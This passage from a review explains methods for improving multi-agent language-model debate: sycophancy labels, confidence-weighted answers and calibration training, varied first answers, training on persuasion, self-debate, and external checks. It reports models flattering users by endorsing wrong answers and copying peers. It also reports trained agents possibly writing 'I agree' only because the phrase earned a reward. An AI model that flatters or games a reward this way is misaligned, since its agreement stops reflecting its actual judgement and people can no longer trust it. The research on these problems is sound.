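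Mixing stubborn and yielding copies of one model should bring only small gains, because a personality assigned before the question can't depend on which copy will be right. If one copy never yields and the other always does, they always end on the stubborn copy's answer, so the pair is exactly as accurate as one copy.

CONSENSAGENT, a method by Pitre and colleagues, refines agents' prompts so that they copy each other less. Yao and colleagues object that it treats sycophancy as purely harmful, although some willingness to yield lets agents adopt correct answers from others. Reducing copying helps only if agents mainly stop copying wrong answers.

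### Telling agents whom to trust

An agent might judge its peers better if it had information about how they usually behave. *Too Polite to Disagree* (Kasprova, Parulekar and colleagues, 2026) tested this with six Llama and Qwen models of 3 to 32 billion weights. A user proposed an answer to a multiple-choice question, and each model gave a one-word verdict on whether the answer was correct. The models then received each other's verdicts and could revise their own over several rounds.

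The researchers first measured how often each model endorsed a user's wrong answer that it would not have chosen itself. They turned the scores into labels from "least sycophantic" to "very sycophantic" and showed each agent its peers' labels. This raised the accuracy of the final majority by 10.5 points, and the same labels raised it by 14 points on 15 new subjects. The smallest Llama model improved most, by 22 points. The Llama models lost influence to the Qwen models.

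However, the user in these experiments was always wrong, so an agent that rejected every claim would have scored 100%. The explanation that came with the labels also mentioned users' incorrect stances, which may have hinted at the answer. Random labels produced a smaller improvement, so a hint probably doesn't explain the whole gain. But only a test in which the user is sometimes right could show whether the labels improve agents' judgement or just make them reject more claims.

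The method also needs a group of different models. Copies of one model would all have the same score, so the labels would give an agent no reason to trust one copy over another.

Hiding whose answer is whose, as Choi and colleagues did, can be done with copies of one model, but it left accuracy largely unchanged.

### Weighting answers by confidence

If agents are more confident in right answers than in wrong ones, giving confident answers more weight should favour the truth. Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Demystifying Multi-Agent Debate*, proved a version of this for the counting model, in which debate without such weighting leaves an agent's expected accuracy unchanged. In their version, an agent adds to its count the confidence attached to each answer it reads, rather than adding one.

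Suppose the agent's neighbours are right with probability $p$, and their average confidence is $w_R$ when they are right and $w_W$ when they are wrong. The right answer's share of the expected new weight is then

$$q = \frac{p\,w_R}{p\,w_R + (1-p)\,w_W}.$$

This is greater than $p$ exactly when $w_R$ is greater than $w_W$. The agent's new belief is a weighted average of its old belief and the new evidence, so evidence that favours the truth raises the belief on average in each round.

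For example, take an agent with a count of 3 for the right answer and 2 for the wrong one, and five independent neighbours that are each right 60% of the time:

| Confidence when right | Confidence when wrong | Average belief in the right answer after one round |
|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 0.60 | 64% |
| 0.75 | 0.75 | 60% |
| 0.60 | 0.90 | 56% |

In the last row, the agents are more confident when they are wrong, and debate makes them less accurate. In the experiment by Hao and colleagues, GPT-4o was almost as confident in its wrong answers as in its right ones. At those confidence levels, the belief would rise by only about a quarter of a point.

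Zhu and colleagues therefore trained Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B to report their confidence more accurately. Apart from scaling, the reward was

$$z \log w + (1-z)\log(1-w),$$

where $w$ is the stated confidence on a scale from 0 to 1, and $z$ is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. An agent that is right with probability $p$ earns the most on average by reporting $w = p$. Before training, a randomly chosen right answer from Llama had higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one about 64% of the time, and afterwards about 76%. For Qwen, the figure rose from 58% to 75%.

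Confidence can improve debate only if the copies that are right on a question are more confident than the copies that are wrong on it. Accurate confidence doesn't guarantee this. Suppose every copy of a model reports 90% confidence on easy questions and 40% on hard ones, and is right exactly that often. The copies are perfectly calibrated, but within any one debate they all report the same number, so weighting by confidence gives all their answers equal weight.

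A second round of training rewarded agents for using each other's confidence to reach the right answer. In debates that started from the same first answers, Qwen corrected more wrong answers and kept more right ones with this training than without it.

At one point during training, the agents stopped discussing each other's reasoning and wrote only a final answer. Zhu and colleagues responded by rewarding phrases such as "I agree", "convinced" and "skeptical". A trained agent may therefore write "I agree" because it has learned that the phrase earns a reward.

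### Starting with more varied answers

Debate can't spread a right answer unless an agent proposes it, either at the start or along the way. Zhu and colleagues drew ten first answers and kept the most varied set of five, to make it more likely that at least one was right. The share of debates in which at least one agent started with the right answer rose from 79% to 91% for Qwen and from 74% to 90% for Llama.

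Selecting varied answers helps when the model's usual answer is wrong, but it weakens the majority when that answer is right. If nine of the ten answers are the same wrong one and the tenth is right, a random five include the right answer only half the time, while the varied five always do. But if seven are right and the other three are different wrong answers, the varied five contain only two right answers, while a random five contain 3.5 on average.

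Zhu and colleagues prove that a group is more likely to reach the right answer when its starting answers vary, but they assume that its chance of doing so never falls as the number of different starting answers grows. In tests without confidence training, starting from varied answers beat a simple vote on most question sets but scored at least 2 points lower on MMLU with both models.

Combining varied answers with confidence training beat a vote on all six question sets with both models, by 0.2 to 6.2 points. In 11 of 12 comparisons, the combination also beat varied answers with similar training that did not reward accurate confidence, though often by less than a point. The vote apparently used models without this training, so some of the advantage over it may come from the training itself.

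### Training on good and bad arguments

Stengel-Eskin, Hase and Bansal (2024), in *Teaching Models to Balance Resisting and Accepting Persuasion*, introduced training that rewards both skills. They had two small models discuss trivia questions, with one trying to persuade and the other either receptive or resistant. At each turn they generated several possible replies, so each conversation branched into a tree. They scored a reply $y$ by whether its answer was right and by the answers that followed from it:

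$$s(y) = \text{correct}(y) + \sum_{y' \text{ replying to } y} s(y').$$

Replies that resisted a false claim or accepted a valid correction scored well if they led to right answers later. The researchers then trained models to prefer the higher-scoring of two replies to the same message. Examples of resistance were more common, so they discarded some to balance the two kinds.

For comparison, they trained other models only to accept or only to resist. These are the results for Llama-3.1-70B when someone argued for misinformation, and when someone replied to its trivia answers with "I don't think so. Are you sure?":

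| Training | Adopted misinformation | Accuracy before the challenge | Accuracy after it |
|---|---|---|---|
| None of this kind | 60.8% | 73.1% | 40.1% |
| Accept only | 85.8% | 65.2% | 55.7% |
| Resist only | 15.1% | 43.9% | 43.5% |
| Both | 22.7% | 73.2% | 73.4% |

The model trained only to resist adopted the least misinformation and lost almost no accuracy when challenged. But its accuracy was much lower to begin with, although this varied widely between training runs.

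In the balanced test, the model had to defend a right answer in half the examples and accept a correction in the other half. Models trained only to resist also resisted the corrections, and performed poorly. Balanced training raised average accuracy across three models from 48.9% to 63.9%. An agent that always yields or always refuses would score 50%, so the original models showed no useful discrimination. After balanced training, discrimination as defined earlier was about 28 points.

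Balanced training also improved teams. When Llama-3.1-70B debated the much smaller Llama-3.1-8B, accuracy fell by 8.7 points if the wrong model spoke first. Balanced training largely removed this effect and raised the team's average accuracy from 71.7% to 74.2%.

Stengel-Eskin and colleagues also found that a trained model tended to switch answers when it already gave the other answer a high probability and its own a low one. The confidence of the two messages mattered little. This protects the model from bluster, but it may also make the model reject a sound argument for an answer to which it gives a low probability.

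Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Learning from Self-Debate*, let a model practise on its own disagreements:

1. The model solves a maths problem several times.
2. The researchers pick two of its attempts, either at random or by taking one with the most common answer and one with the second most common.
3. The model reads both attempts and answers again.
4. It earns $+1$ for each right answer and $-1$ for each wrong one, on both the first attempts and the later ones.

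The more common answer is right more often, so the researchers shuffled the order of the answers to stop the model from learning to pick whichever came first. The reward doesn't depend on whether the model switched answers, so the model earns the same for keeping a right answer as for adopting one.

Liu and colleagues explain the expected benefit by adding a "private critique" to the counting model. After reading its peers, an agent also adds counts based on its own assessment. Take the agent with counts of 3 and 2 again, and suppose its critique adds five more, four of them on average for the right answer. Its five neighbours add 3 and 2 on average, so its expected belief becomes

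$$\frac{3+3+4}{5+5+5} = 67\%,$$

up from 60%. If the same thing happens again, the belief reaches only about 69%, because each new round is a smaller part of what the agent has already counted. Meanwhile the agents' answers become more alike, so a vote gains less from combining them. This could explain why debates often improve for a round or two and then stop improving or get worse.

Liu and colleagues report that their three small Qwen models improved both in debate and when working alone. Better debate scores therefore don't prove that the models became better judges of their peers' work. When both attempts in a training example are wrong, a model can earn the reward only by solving the problem again, which is a useful skill but different from judging others' work.

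### Checking answers outside the debate

Most of the methods that raised accuracy used known right answers, either to train the agents or to choose which cases to apply the method to. Those answers aren't available for a new question, but an external check can sometimes replace them.

In the concert problem, an agent can check each proposed answer against the reported audience. The result doesn't depend on how many agents support 38.4 or how confidently they write. Running a program against tests has the same advantage, as does using software to verify each step of a formal proof.

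Suppose a program has a 50% chance of being right, and a set of tests passes every right program and one wrong program in ten. If the program passes, the chance that it is right rises to

$$\frac{0.5}{0.5 + 0.5 \times 0.1} \approx 91\%.$$

The tests can reject a faulty program even when every copy makes the same error and would vote for it. They lose this advantage if the same model writes them and misunderstands the task in the same way.

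The main experiment by Hao and colleagues suggests that checking whether answers are correct could help a lot. Agents that had kept a wrong answer when working alone usually failed to adopt the right one even when a peer had it, and other agents gave up right answers. A perfect check would have prevented both kinds of mistake. Hao and colleagues conclude that a practical remedy needs a verifier or some other validated signal of correctness.

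With such a check, though, much of the debate becomes unnecessary, because a developer could test all the agents' first answers and keep one that passes. Debate would still be useful if reading each other's work led the agents to an answer none of them had at first, as in the download problem.

Checks also cover only part of most questions. A proof checker confirms that a proof establishes a formal statement, but not that the statement matches what the person asking meant. If both agents in the concert problem wrongly assume that the true audience is 80% of the reported one, a calculator will confirm that 0.8 times 48 is 38.4, even though the answer is wrong.

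An agent can check a historical date in a reliable source, but it has to wait for the event to check a forecast, which may be too late to help. When agents judge which research plan is more promising or which policy is fairer, they can check individual facts and calculations, but no test settles the final answer. They may all agree after checking what they can and still share the same mistake.
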